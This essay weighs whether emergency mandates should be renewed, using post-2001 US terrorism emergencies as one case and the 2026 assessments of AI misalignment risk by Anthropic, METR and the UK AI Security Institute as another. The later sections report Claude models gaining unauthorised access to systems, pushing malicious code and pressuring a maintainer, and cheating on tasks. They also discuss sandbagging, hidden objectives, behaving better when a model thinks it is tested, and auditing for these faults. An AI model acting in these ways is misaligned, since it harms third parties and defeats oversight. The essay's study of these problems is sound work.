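The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overrule presidents in this way, and two years later Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both houses. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end President Trump's emergency on the southern border. He vetoed both resolutions, and neither got the two-thirds majority needed to override him. By February 2025 only one such resolution had become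 law, the one that ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023.

Congress has mostly ignored the six-month review. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee carried it out twice in 1980, for an emergency over Iran. From then until 2005, the Congressional Research Service found no public record of any committee discussing whether to end an emergency. Members treat the rule as permission to vote, not as a duty. The emergency of September 2001 had gone through 50 six-month periods by September 2026. By February 2025, Congress had acted on 13 resolutions to end emergencies, none of which concerned that one.

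The act's expiry date therefore works well in principle. But the president who holds the powers also decides whether to renew them, and can do so with a document shorter than a page.

### Twenty-five renewals

In *Proclamation 7463*, Bush (2001) based the emergency on the attacks and "the continuing and immediate threat of further attacks on the United States". The laws he cited mostly concern military personnel. One lets the government call up as many as a million reservists for up to two years. Without an emergency, the president can call up at most 200,000 for up to a year.

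These powers are narrower than those many people associate with the response to the attacks. Nine days later Bush declared a separate emergency to impose financial sanctions on terrorists. Michael McConnell points out in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* that Bush turned to Congress for the wars and for wider surveillance. Airport checkpoints would stay open if the emergency of 14 September ended.

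Bush first renewed the emergency a year later. In *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks*, Bush (2002) gave one reason, "Because the terrorist threat continues", and listed the orders he was keeping, including those on reservists and military construction. In his 2007 notice he gave the same reason but replaced the list with a general reference to "the powers and authorities adopted to deal with that emergency". Obama repeated both phrases in his 2013 notice, two years after American forces had killed Osama bin Laden, and Trump repeated them in his 2025 notice.

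Presidents also send Congress a covering message. In the 2002 message, Bush wrote that the "terrorist threat that led to the declaration" continued, and Trump used the same sentence in 2025. *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the latest notice, from September 2026, which again gives the reason that "the terrorist threat continues".

The notices from 2002, 2007, 2019 and 2025 name no condition for ending the emergency and contain no evidence that the threat continues. In them, the presidents assert premise 4 of the argument for continuing, that the threat persists, but do not claim that the emergency powers are suppressing it.

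In September 2002 the bare assertion was reasonable, because the attacks were a year old and the group behind them was still active. But if a president would sign the same sentence whether the threat had grown or shrunk, readers learn nothing new about the threat from the 25th notice.

The threat has also changed. Lachter (2026) writes in *America built a fortress after 9/11* that the FBI now considers lone actors radicalised online the greatest terrorist threat, rather than al-Qaeda's complex plots. Levitt (2026) warns in *The Looming Terrorist Threats to America* that counterterrorism officials have to do more with less. Both may be right, which would be a good reason to pay for more investigators but little reason to keep the power to call up a million reservists, who are of little use against someone planning an attack alone at home. Emergency powers to address the new threat would need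 their own justification, as did the attempt to turn the Y2K coordination center into a cybersecurity center.

Presidents have sometimes given more specific reasons for other emergencies. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) renews the emergency declared in 1979 because relations with Iran have not returned to normal and the two countries are still carrying out agreements they made in 1981. Anyone can check both claims, and together they imply when the emergency should end. The emergency has still lasted 47 years, so a condition for ending an emergency does not help much if it is very hard to meet.

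In October 2017 Trump also used the 2001 emergency for a purpose that had little to do with terrorism. He amended one of Bush's original orders to add powers to recall retired members of the armed forces. The Pentagon said this would help with a shortage of pilots. The Air Force was about 1,500 pilots short, and *Trump Lets Air Force Recall 1K Retired Pilots* (2017) reports that it could bring back as many as 1,000. Two days later the Air Force told the Associated Press that it did not currently intend to recall anyone (Associated Press, *Air Force*, 2017). Even so, the order gave the armed forces a reason to want the emergency renewed that did not depend on how many terrorists there were.

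### A threat scale that never fell below yellow

In March 2002 the government introduced a colour-coded scale to tell the public how serious the terrorist threat was. Its five levels were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). For nine years officials kept the national level at yellow or orange, and they never used blue or green. They used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there broke up a plot to blow up airliners.

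The Canadian magazine Policy Options explains that the government abandoned the scale because hardly anyone, even among emergency workers, paid attention to it. People get used to a warning that never stops. In 2011 the government replaced the scale with alerts that each have an end date.

Perhaps the threat was above "guarded" for all nine years, but the public couldn't tell, because officials never explained what evidence would lead them to lower the level to "guarded". Officials also had the same lopsided incentives as the managers who paid for Y2K repairs. An official who lowered the level would be blamed for any attack that followed, but would get little credit if none did.

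Officials usually raised the level from yellow to orange because of particular intelligence and lowered it when the alarm had passed, so these changes conveyed some information. But the changes could not show whether the underlying danger was falling from year to year. If officials would have chosen yellow whether the country contained five serious plotters or 500, nobody could tell from the level which was true.

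### How many attacks the spending would have to prevent

Nobody can count the attacks that security measures have prevented, so the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart asked how many the measures would have to prevent to be worth their cost. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they applied this break-even analysis to domestic security spending, which is much larger than anything the emergency declaration pays for.

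The calculation needs three numbers. C is the yearly cost of the added security, L is the loss from one successful attack, and r is the share of the risk that the added security removes. The spending breaks even when

attacks per year = C ÷ (L × r).

Mueller and Stewart put C at $75 billion, the yearly increase in spending since 2001. They assumed that older security measures already removed 50% of the risk and that the new ones removed another 45%, so r is 0.45. That is generous to the new measures, since it leaves only 5% of the risk. One of their examples was a car bomb like the one that failed to explode in New York's Times Square in May 2010, for which they set L at $100 million. The sum is

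$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks per year.

The new spending would therefore be worth its cost only if, without any security measures, terrorists would succeed with about 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day. The new measures would stop 750 of them, which at $100 million each comes to $75 billion.

The answer changes a great deal with the size of the attack.

| Loss from one attack | Attacks per year needed to break even |
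|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 |
| $1 billion | 167 |
| $5 billion | 33 |
| $200 billion, roughly the scale of 2001 | 0.83, or five every six years |

Defenders of the spending can best reply that it is meant to prevent a rare catastrophe, and that $200 billion is too low an estimate of the loss from one. Zhang cites an estimate that the wars after 2001 cost the United States at least $8 trillion. If that counts as part of the loss, the spending breaks even if it prevents one such attack every 48 years, a rate many people would find plausible. However, the government chose to fight those wars, and if it can count the cost of its own reaction as damage, it can justify almost any precaution by promising to overreact.

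Break-even analysis also cannot show how many attacks were coming, only how many the measures would have to prevent to justify their cost. Defenders who say the measures mainly prevent car bombs need evidence of well over a thousand potential attacks a year, and those who say the measures prevent another attack like that of 11 September 2001 need evidence that some group could carry one out.

The same method can separate good measures from bad ones. In a 2008 study of airline security, Stewart and Mueller estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life they saved, while armed air marshals cost about $180 million. American regulators usually accept a cost of several million dollars per life, which is far more than the doors cost and far less than the marshals did. A stronger door also keeps working with little further effort, whereas air marshals have to keep flying.

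### The airport tests

In 2015 American news media reported that undercover government testers had got forbidden items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests, or 96%. With only 70 tests, the true rate could have been from about 88% to 99%. In 2017 reporters learned of a new round of tests in which the rate was around 80%.

These rates make it hard to credit the screeners with the absence of bombings. At the 2015 rate, the chance of screeners catching two attackers out of two would be about 0.2%, yet nobody had bombed an airliner leaving an American airport since 2001. The testers may have known more about the system than a real attacker would, so the tests may understate how well the screeners perform. But even if screeners caught half of all attackers, they would stop five out of five only about 3% of the time. So very few people can have tried, or something other than the screeners must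 have stopped them. There are three main explanations for the absence of bombings.

The first explanation is that there were few attackers. Mueller and Stewart favour this one, and the best evidence for it comes from places with little or no protection. Americans crowd into shopping malls and commuter trains every day without passing a checkpoint. If airport security had merely turned away many determined terrorists, many of them would be expected to have attacked these places instead. Such attacks have happened, including in Orlando and New Orleans, but far too rarely to suggest that there were many attackers.

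Another possibility is deterrence. Screeners who miss most items can still deter an attacker who thinks they are good at their job, or who won't risk years of planning even when the chance of getting caught is small. Deterrence does happen. Iyman Faris, an Ohio truck driver working for al-Qaeda, considered cutting the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge. He decided that the bridge's security and structure made success unlikely, and in 2003 he sent his contacts a coded message that "the weather is too hot".

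If fear of the screeners had been holding back many attackers, the 2015 news reports that screeners had missed almost everything in tests should have encouraged them. The reports accidentally tested this by taking away much of the screeners' reputation while leaving the checkpoints in place. No wave of attempts followed. The agency retrained its staff after the tests, so this was not a clean experiment, but it counts against the idea that the screeners' reputation was the main deterrent.

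The remaining explanation is that other layers of defence prevented attacks. Intelligence officers and police can stop a plot long before the attackers reach an airport, as the British did in 2006. Passengers also helped to overpower a man with a bomb in his shoe in December 2001 and one with a bomb in his underwear in December 2009, both on flights from Europe. Both bombs had failed to go off properly.

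The evidence best fits the explanation that there were few capable attackers, that investigators stopped some of them, and that a few others gave up. It suggests that what screeners caught explains little of the scarcity of attacks. Checkpoints may still be useful, because a country with no screening might attract people who currently do not consider attacking aircraft. But the scarcity of attacks is a poor argument for the particular checkpoints the country has.

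### What foiled plots show

Defenders can point to plots that investigators uncovered, as well as to the quiet. In 2013 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, counted 60 terrorist plots against the United States since the attacks of 2001. It judged that the authorities had stopped 53 of them long before the public was in danger.

Foiled plots are much better evidence that the threat was real than an absence of attacks, because each plot shows that somebody wanted to carry out an attack. But sixty plots in about 12 years is five a year, far fewer than the break-even analysis requires for small attacks. Even if the $75 billion a year had stopped all five and older measures had stopped none, each plot would have had to threaten an average of $15 billion in damage for the spending to break even.

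Mueller and Stewart studied 50 Islamist plots for a 2012 article and found that most of the people involved were incompetent. In some cases a government informant supplied the fake bomb, and it is hard to know whether the plotter would have got anywhere without the informant. But a sting can also catch a dangerous person before he meets someone with a real bomb.

A list of foiled plots also doesn't show which powers foiled them. In 2013 the director of the National Security Agency, General Keith Alexander, defended two of its surveillance programmes by saying they had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots and other activities. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then examined the secret files. In January 2014 it reported that the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records had not made a concrete difference in any investigation of a threat to the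 United States. In July it reported that the other programme, which targeted foreigners abroad, had been valuable and helped disrupt plots.

That review is a good model for testing an emergency mandate. The reviewers did not work for the agency and could read the secret evidence. They judged each programme separately and reached both favourable and unfavourable findings. Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015, when the law behind it was due to expire.

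Deterred attacks are harder to count than foiled ones. In The Defense Post's *The Warning Dilemma*, the intelligence analyst Jacob Scheidemann describes a tip that terrorists plan to attack a concert. The police send extra officers and nothing happens. Either the tip was wrong or the attackers saw the officers and gave up. Scheidemann suggests recording how suspects behave after a warning, such as whether a hostile group suddenly stops communicating or a suspicious vehicle turns back. He also suggests that analysts write down in advance how likely they think the attack is.

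His first suggestion is useful, because a vehicle is more likely to turn back when officers appear if there was a plot than if the tip was wrong. The second needs an outside check. Suppose analysts give each of 100 attacks a 95% chance of happening, the police respond to every warning, and none of the attacks happens. The analysts could claim 95 successes, but they would have the same record if all 100 tips were false. The 95% figure could be tested only if the analysts had also made predictions that the police could not act on, so that someone could count how many came true. Scheidemann wants agencies to use these numbers to argue for funding, which is another reason for someone outside the agencies to check them.

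### Whether government bodies ever end

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman tested the common assumption that government bodies, once created, never go away. He listed 175 organisations within the federal government in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85%, still existed in 1973. On average, about one in 300 closed each year.

In 2002 another political scientist, David Lewis, reached a very different result in *The Politics of Agency Termination*. He found that 62% of the federal agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997.

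Much of the difference probably comes from how Kaufman and Lewis counted. The organisations on Kaufman's 1923 list had already survived their early years, and his method missed any that the government both created and closed between his two dates. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, for example, lasted about two years, so a comparison of lists from 1973 and 2023 would miss it. Lewis counted such short-lived bodies. However, another agency can take over the work of one that ends, so Lewis's 62% is not the share of government tasks that stopped. His figure is better evidence about new bodies, while Kaufman's is better evidence about those that have already lasted for decades.

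Neither of them studied emergency declarations, which have no staff or building to defend. The Brennan Center's June 2026 list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, allows a similar count. Presidents declared 32 emergencies under the act before the one of 14 September 2001. They have since revoked 22 of these and let one expire, and eight are still in force. Nobody seems to have ended or renewed the remaining one, declared in April 1980. So about 72% have clearly ended, although in at least four cases the president revoked an emergency in the same order that declared a new one on much the same subject.

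Presidents can easily renew emergencies, but some do end, and many of those that ended concerned a particular government or conflict. President George H. W. Bush revoked the emergency over Nicaragua in March 1990, a few weeks after its Sandinista government lost an election, and the one over Panama in April, a few months after American forces overthrew Manuel Noriega. President George W. Bush revoked the one over Iraq in 2004, the year after American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein. Those still in force include emergencies over drug traffickers and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, though also ones over Iran, Cuba and Sudan, so the pattern is not perfect. A president can see when a hostile government has lost power, but somebody will probably always be planning a terrorist attack.

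## Anthropic's 2026 claim of low AI risk and METR's review

Presidents have renewed the emergency of September 2001 with short notices that contain no evidence that the threat continues. The AI company Anthropic offered much more in August 2026, when it published a 186-page report assessing the dangers of the models behind its assistant Claude. It judged that, as of 15 July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend.

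Anthropic's rating of AI risk as low matters to anyone deciding whether governments need special powers over AI, though Anthropic itself has no emergency mandate. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, and people disagree about why. Anthropic sells its models, so it gains if people believe the risk is low. WHO's smallpox staff had a similar interest in good news, and WHO asked outsiders to check their work. METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim in October.

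### How Anthropic reached its rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that the company uses only internally. Anthropic listed eight ways a model with access to an organisation's systems might misuse that access and make a catastrophe more likely. For example, a model could deliberately do poor safety research, corrupt the training of later models, escape to computers outside the company's control, or distort decisions within a government.

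In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's definition of misalignment and mostly approves of it. Under this definition, a computation inside a model is misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model. This includes computations nobody can observe, but not honest mistakes or sloppy work. Mowshowitz objects that the threat model therefore neglects an AI that does great damage as a side effect of pursuing something else. As with the smallpox certificate, a low rating covers only the dangers the assessors looked for.

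Anthropic divided misalignment into kinds it had reason to think existed and kinds it did not know about. An unknown kind could be pervasive, appearing in a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in conditions so narrow that testing might miss them. For each kind, Anthropic calculated risk as

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

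It gave these factors ratings in words, not numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance and harm | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It has occurred, but the expected harm is low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Low |

Mowshowitz disputes the rating for preventing harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment. He argues that if such misalignment existed, Anthropic must have failed to detect it, and so would probably fail to prevent the harm too. He is right that the factors are linked. Multiplying two small estimates is misleading if finding the first one wrong would also undermine the second.

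Most of the ratings depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods people use to check on them. In Anthropic's tests, models were bad at reasoning without leaving traces and at hiding what they did. If the claim is true, finding no sign of plotting is good evidence that there is none, as the missing traces of the sea were for Dugald Bell. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims fail if this one is false. A model that is good at hiding things might also hide that ability from the testers, though Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's claim is probably true for now.

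Anthropic thought its arguments, taken at face value, supported a rating of "very low", the same as in its previous report, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Raising the rating after bad news counts in Anthropic's favour, because it had a commercial reason to leave the rating alone.

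### How well Anthropic would notice an attempt

Anthropic's case for preventing harm also relies on repetition. It argued that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts to cause a catastrophe, that many of these would occur where monitors could see them, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. Repeated chances to detect something can make up for weak detection, as they did with smallpox. But a model that could tell when it was being monitored might make every attempt out of sight, and then more attempts would not raise the chance of catching it.

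The incidents of 2026 tested how quickly Anthropic notices trouble. In July its staff searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. They found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other people's computer systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed none of this until trouble at OpenAI prompted the search.

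The July search also missed a fourth case, from January. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). They then scanned about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

Finding all four cases again is modest evidence that the scan works, since a scan that caught only half of such cases would find all four about 6% of the time. But all four came from tests built by one outside partner, and staff had already found them by other means, so they are a poor guide to how well the scan would catch something subtler. Using Claude as the reviewer is another weakness, because it might share the faults it is looking for.

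Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the summer's incidents on poor security and on two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. So the low risk rating meant that Anthropic did not expect the models' known faults to lead to a catastrophe, not that the models were well behaved.

### What METR concluded

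METR had reviewed similar claims before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from two earlier Claude models was low, partly because their capabilities were limited. In March, METR (2026) warned that a newer model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on a different risk, that AI would automate research. It accepted the company's conclusion but found that the report didn't contain enough evidence to establish it.

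Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

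A "low" rating from such methods is weak evidence, just as Burma's search for pockmarks was weak evidence that smallpox had gone. METR's own reason is easier to check, because testers can set a model a hard task and see whether it succeeds, while a model with dangerous aims may behave in a test exactly like one without them. Tests of ability can still mislead if a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does worse than it can, but they require less trust in the model than an assessment of its aims does.

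Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. By comparison, the board that examined the National Security Agency's telephone records programme could read the agency's secret files.

METR had much more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot fully check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found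 most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's word. The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, identifies the deeper problem that AI companies do not make standard, structured claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify, so auditors have little to check. A company that says only that risk is "low" has not said what observation would prove it wrong.

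### Why the reason for low risk matters

METR's verdict mostly fits the explanation that the threat has not yet arrived, while Anthropic's arguments about monitoring and prevention would fit the explanation that people are containing it. Both explanations predict a year without a catastrophe, but they have different consequences.

If safeguards were restraining models that could otherwise cause a catastrophe, the absence of one would be some evidence that the safeguards worked, and maintaining them might be enough to keep the risk low for a while. But if the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, the safeguards have not yet been tested against the danger they are meant to stop, so the absence of a catastrophe is no evidence that they would work. It is also no evidence that the models are well aligned, because a weak model would fail to cause a catastrophe whatever its aims were.

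A finding that the threat has not yet arrived also goes out of date as models improve. METR's main measure of improvement is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which are largely software work, the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

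At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. It would have grown by about 85% between 15 July, the date of Anthropic's rating, and 20 October, when METR published its review. By the time METR published the new figures a month later, it would have more than doubled from its July level.

Nobody knows what time horizon a model would need to cause a catastrophe, or whether any single figure would settle it. If the dangerous level were 1,000 hours and the trend continued from 27 hours, models would reach it in about 19 months. If that estimate were ten times too low and the level were really 10,000 hours, they would need only another 12 months, so a dangerous level that seems far away is not a good reason to relax.

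Time horizons do not measure the ability to carry out a long, secret plan, and that ability may improve more slowly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse at work requiring judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. On the other hand, the time horizons are for public models, while Anthropic's rating also covered an internal one. Anthropic listed as a limitation of its assessment that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

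A low risk rating based on models' limited ability should name the models it covers and expire when a substantially more capable one comes into use. Anthropic limits its rating to models that existed on a given date, so a reader who quotes it in December as a finding about AI in general is relying on an outdated rating.

### The UK institute's replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident with Mythos 5. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cybersecurity test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and pressured its maintainer. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off some of its safety filters. AISI found that no harm had resulted. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records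 of the incident when it published its August report.

In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in which its researchers replayed the scenario with Mythos 5 and other Claude models. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. But when the researchers asked it separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful, so its answers about right and wrong did not reliably predict its actions. Mythos 5 may not have believed that the target was real. If so, testers cannot convince a model that the stakes are real simply by describing them.

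Newer Claude models attacked less often, possibly because Anthropic had trained them better. They also wrote more often that they were being tested, so they might have behaved better because they thought somebody was watching. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

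It is hard to tell whether a model attacks less often in tests because of better training or because it recognises the tests. Suppose an old model attacks in 40% of runs and a new one in 10%. Better training could have lowered the rate to 10% everywhere. But the new model's overall rate would also be 10% if it recognised 75% of the runs as tests, never attacked in those, and attacked in 40% of the rest. It would then be no safer than the old model when it thinks the situation is real. Researchers could look separately at the runs in which the model did not mention a test, but it might have recognised some of those too.

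Awareness of a test could also make a model attack more freely, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation expects no real victims. The newer models might therefore be safer in real use than in the replay. Nobody can say whether the measured rate is too low or too high without knowing how a model's behavior changes when it believes it is being tested.

Mowshowitz argues that awareness of testing undermines an assessment most when the model is dangerously misaligned. That seems right, because a model with aims to hide has a strong reason to behave better during tests, which a well-aligned model lacks. The lower attack rate is therefore good news about the newer models, but it is not yet strong evidence that they are safe.

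### Comparisons with Y2K and other alarms

While evaluators argued about test results, other writers questioned the warnings about AI in general. John Mueller, a political scientist who helped calculate how many terrorist attacks American security spending would have to prevent to be justified, published *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* in September 2026. Kenneth Smith's *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K* followed in November. Both liken warnings about AI to earlier alarms. Their opponents include researchers and company leaders. According to Cotra, these people concluded after the summer's incidents that the danger of losing control of AI was urgent enough to slow development.

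There is a good case for the comparison. People have often predicted disasters that never came, and those who warn of them seldom suffer much for being wrong. The 1998 fears about embedded chips were greatly exaggerated, and most small firms that ignored the Y2K campaign had little trouble. The AI incidents described above happened in tests without the usual cyber safeguards, and none came close to a catastrophe. METR, which exists to look for such dangers, agreed that the risk from misalignment was low in July. It mainly credited the models' limited abilities, which a sceptic can cite against the claim that safeguards have prevented a catastrophe.

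A list of past false alarms can mislead, though, because it may include dangers that people averted. Suppose that of 20 past alarms, 15 were false, three led people to prevent a real disaster, and two ended in disaster. Someone who counts only the two disasters as real dangers will think that 90% of the alarms were false, when 75% were. The correction matters, but it gives alarmed people only limited support, since most of the alarms in this example were still false.

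A second reply to the sceptics is that models in 2026 have limited ability. If the danger depends on more capable models, the absence of catastrophes so far does little to show that it is imaginary. This reply also has a weakness, because people could use it after every quiet year, always placing the danger in the next generation of models. To avoid that, they need to say in advance roughly what level of ability they think is dangerous. They also need to accept that they were wrong if models pass that level without the predicted trouble and without safeguards that could explain its absence.

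Y2K is also more useful as an example of how to settle the argument than as a guide to its outcome. Engineers knew what the fault was, and in late 1999 critics could cite their chip tests as well as the lack of disasters. Sceptics about AI have no comparable result, because no test has shown that the models' aims are harmless. The people giving the warnings do have some evidence from inspection, since Claude models attacked systems outside the tests. But Y2K engineers also found many real faults, most of which would only have been a nuisance. The attacks prove that the models can do harm in pursuit of a task, but not that more capable models would cause a catastrophe.

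Sceptics and people alarmed about AI risk should both have to name evidence that would change their minds. Years without a catastrophe don't provide that evidence for either side, and a sceptic who will be convinced only by a catastrophe will be convinced too late. Unauthorised attacks on real computers would have been a reasonable warning sign to name in 2025, and anyone who named it then should be more worried now. Someone who fears misalignment should become less worried if newer models stop attacking in tests they demonstrably cannot tell from real use.

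## Tests that could show AI risk has fallen

WHO could certify the end of smallpox because its searchers would almost certainly have found the disease if it had still been spreading. Nobody can yet say that tests of AI models would almost certainly find dangerous aims if the models had them. If a government gave an agency an emergency mandate over AI, a certificate ending that mandate would be weak evidence that the risk had fallen unless the tests behind it would probably have detected a dangerous model.

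### What a certificate would have to state

A certificate should give the reason why the risk is low, because different reasons need different evidence and lead to different decisions.

| Reason for the low risk | What it would mean for AI | Evidence that could support it | Consequence for the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat removed | Nobody has a dangerous model or the means to build one | Inspection of computing centres and existing models | End it |
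| Threat repaired | Developers can train highly capable models without dangerous aims, and will go on doing so unsupervised | Audits of those models with a known detection rate | End it |
| Threat held down | Some models have dangerous aims, but monitoring stops them from acting on those aims | Trials of whether the monitoring catches deliberate attempts | Keep the monitoring |
| Threat not yet arrived | Models are too weak to cause a catastrophe | Tests of ability | Decide again when a more capable model appears |

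It is hard to see how anyone could certify that the threat has been removed, since people would still know how to train models. It is more realistic to claim that the threat has been repaired, but the evidence has to show that the fix will outlast the emergency body, as the Y2K repairs did. Jurkovic and colleagues' conclusion about Anthropic's July models supports only the claim that the threat has not yet arrived.

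Before anyone runs the tests, the certificate should also name the results that would block it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, objects that Anthropic never gave even a rough idea of how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave to count as having dangerous goals. Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs on one set of long software tasks. Without a limit set in advance, the company can call that rate a minor flaw while a critic calls it proof of danger.

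Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research was specific enough for METR to dispute, but Anthropic updated it between one risk report and the next. Although there may be good reasons to update a threshold, a body that can do so after seeing the results has not really committed to it.

Finally, the certificate needs a measured detection rate and a list of the models it covers, because a rate measured on one model may not hold for the next. Suppose an old model has 100 hidden faults and auditors find half of them, while a new model has 500 and the auditors find a tenth. They will report 50 faults both times, so the new model will look no worse. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this problem. If nobody knows what share of the hidden failures an audit finds, the audit gives only an upper limit on how well aligned the AI is. If detection gets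 worse as systems grow, the audited figure can stay flat while true alignment falls towards zero. The result applies to audits that add newly found failures to those already known, whereas an audit that samples the hardest cases can make a system look worse than it is.

### Planting flaws for auditors to find

Auditors need real cases to measure a detection rate, but nobody has a set of models known to have developed dangerous aims by themselves. Researchers therefore train models to have a particular flaw and test whether auditors who don't know about it can find it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

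Samuel Marks and colleagues set the pattern for such tests in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high scores from its reward model, the automatic grader that scores answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

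This showed that auditors can sometimes uncover an aim that a model has learned to hide, but the test included only one flaw, which is too few to establish a useful detection rate. Even if each team counts as a separate trial, three successes out of four are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The teams also examined no sound models, so the test could not measure how often they would have wrongly flagged one.

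*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added honest models to the auditing game. One team prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and the other three performed honestly but had odd, harmless habits. After 160 person-hours, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and mistaking all three honest models for sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

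The false accusations matter as much as the miss, because an auditor who called every model dangerous would find every planted flaw. A perfect detection rate is therefore informative only if the test also includes sound models. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, and one team of auditors are too few for any statistical guarantee. Their models were also made to fool the auditors, and may have been harder to catch than a model that starts sandbagging by accident.

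Anthropic had better results when it tested a lighter version of its audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company and mixed them with two harmless versions (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results, and he identified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

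The automated agent alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but left it out when it summarised thousands of conversations. A detection rate therefore applies to the whole procedure, including the people in it, and a company that later replaced the human reader with software would have to measure the rate again.

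For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to impossible programming problems, and trained them not to confess. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. It found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best tool.

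The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The investigator was one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger one might do better.

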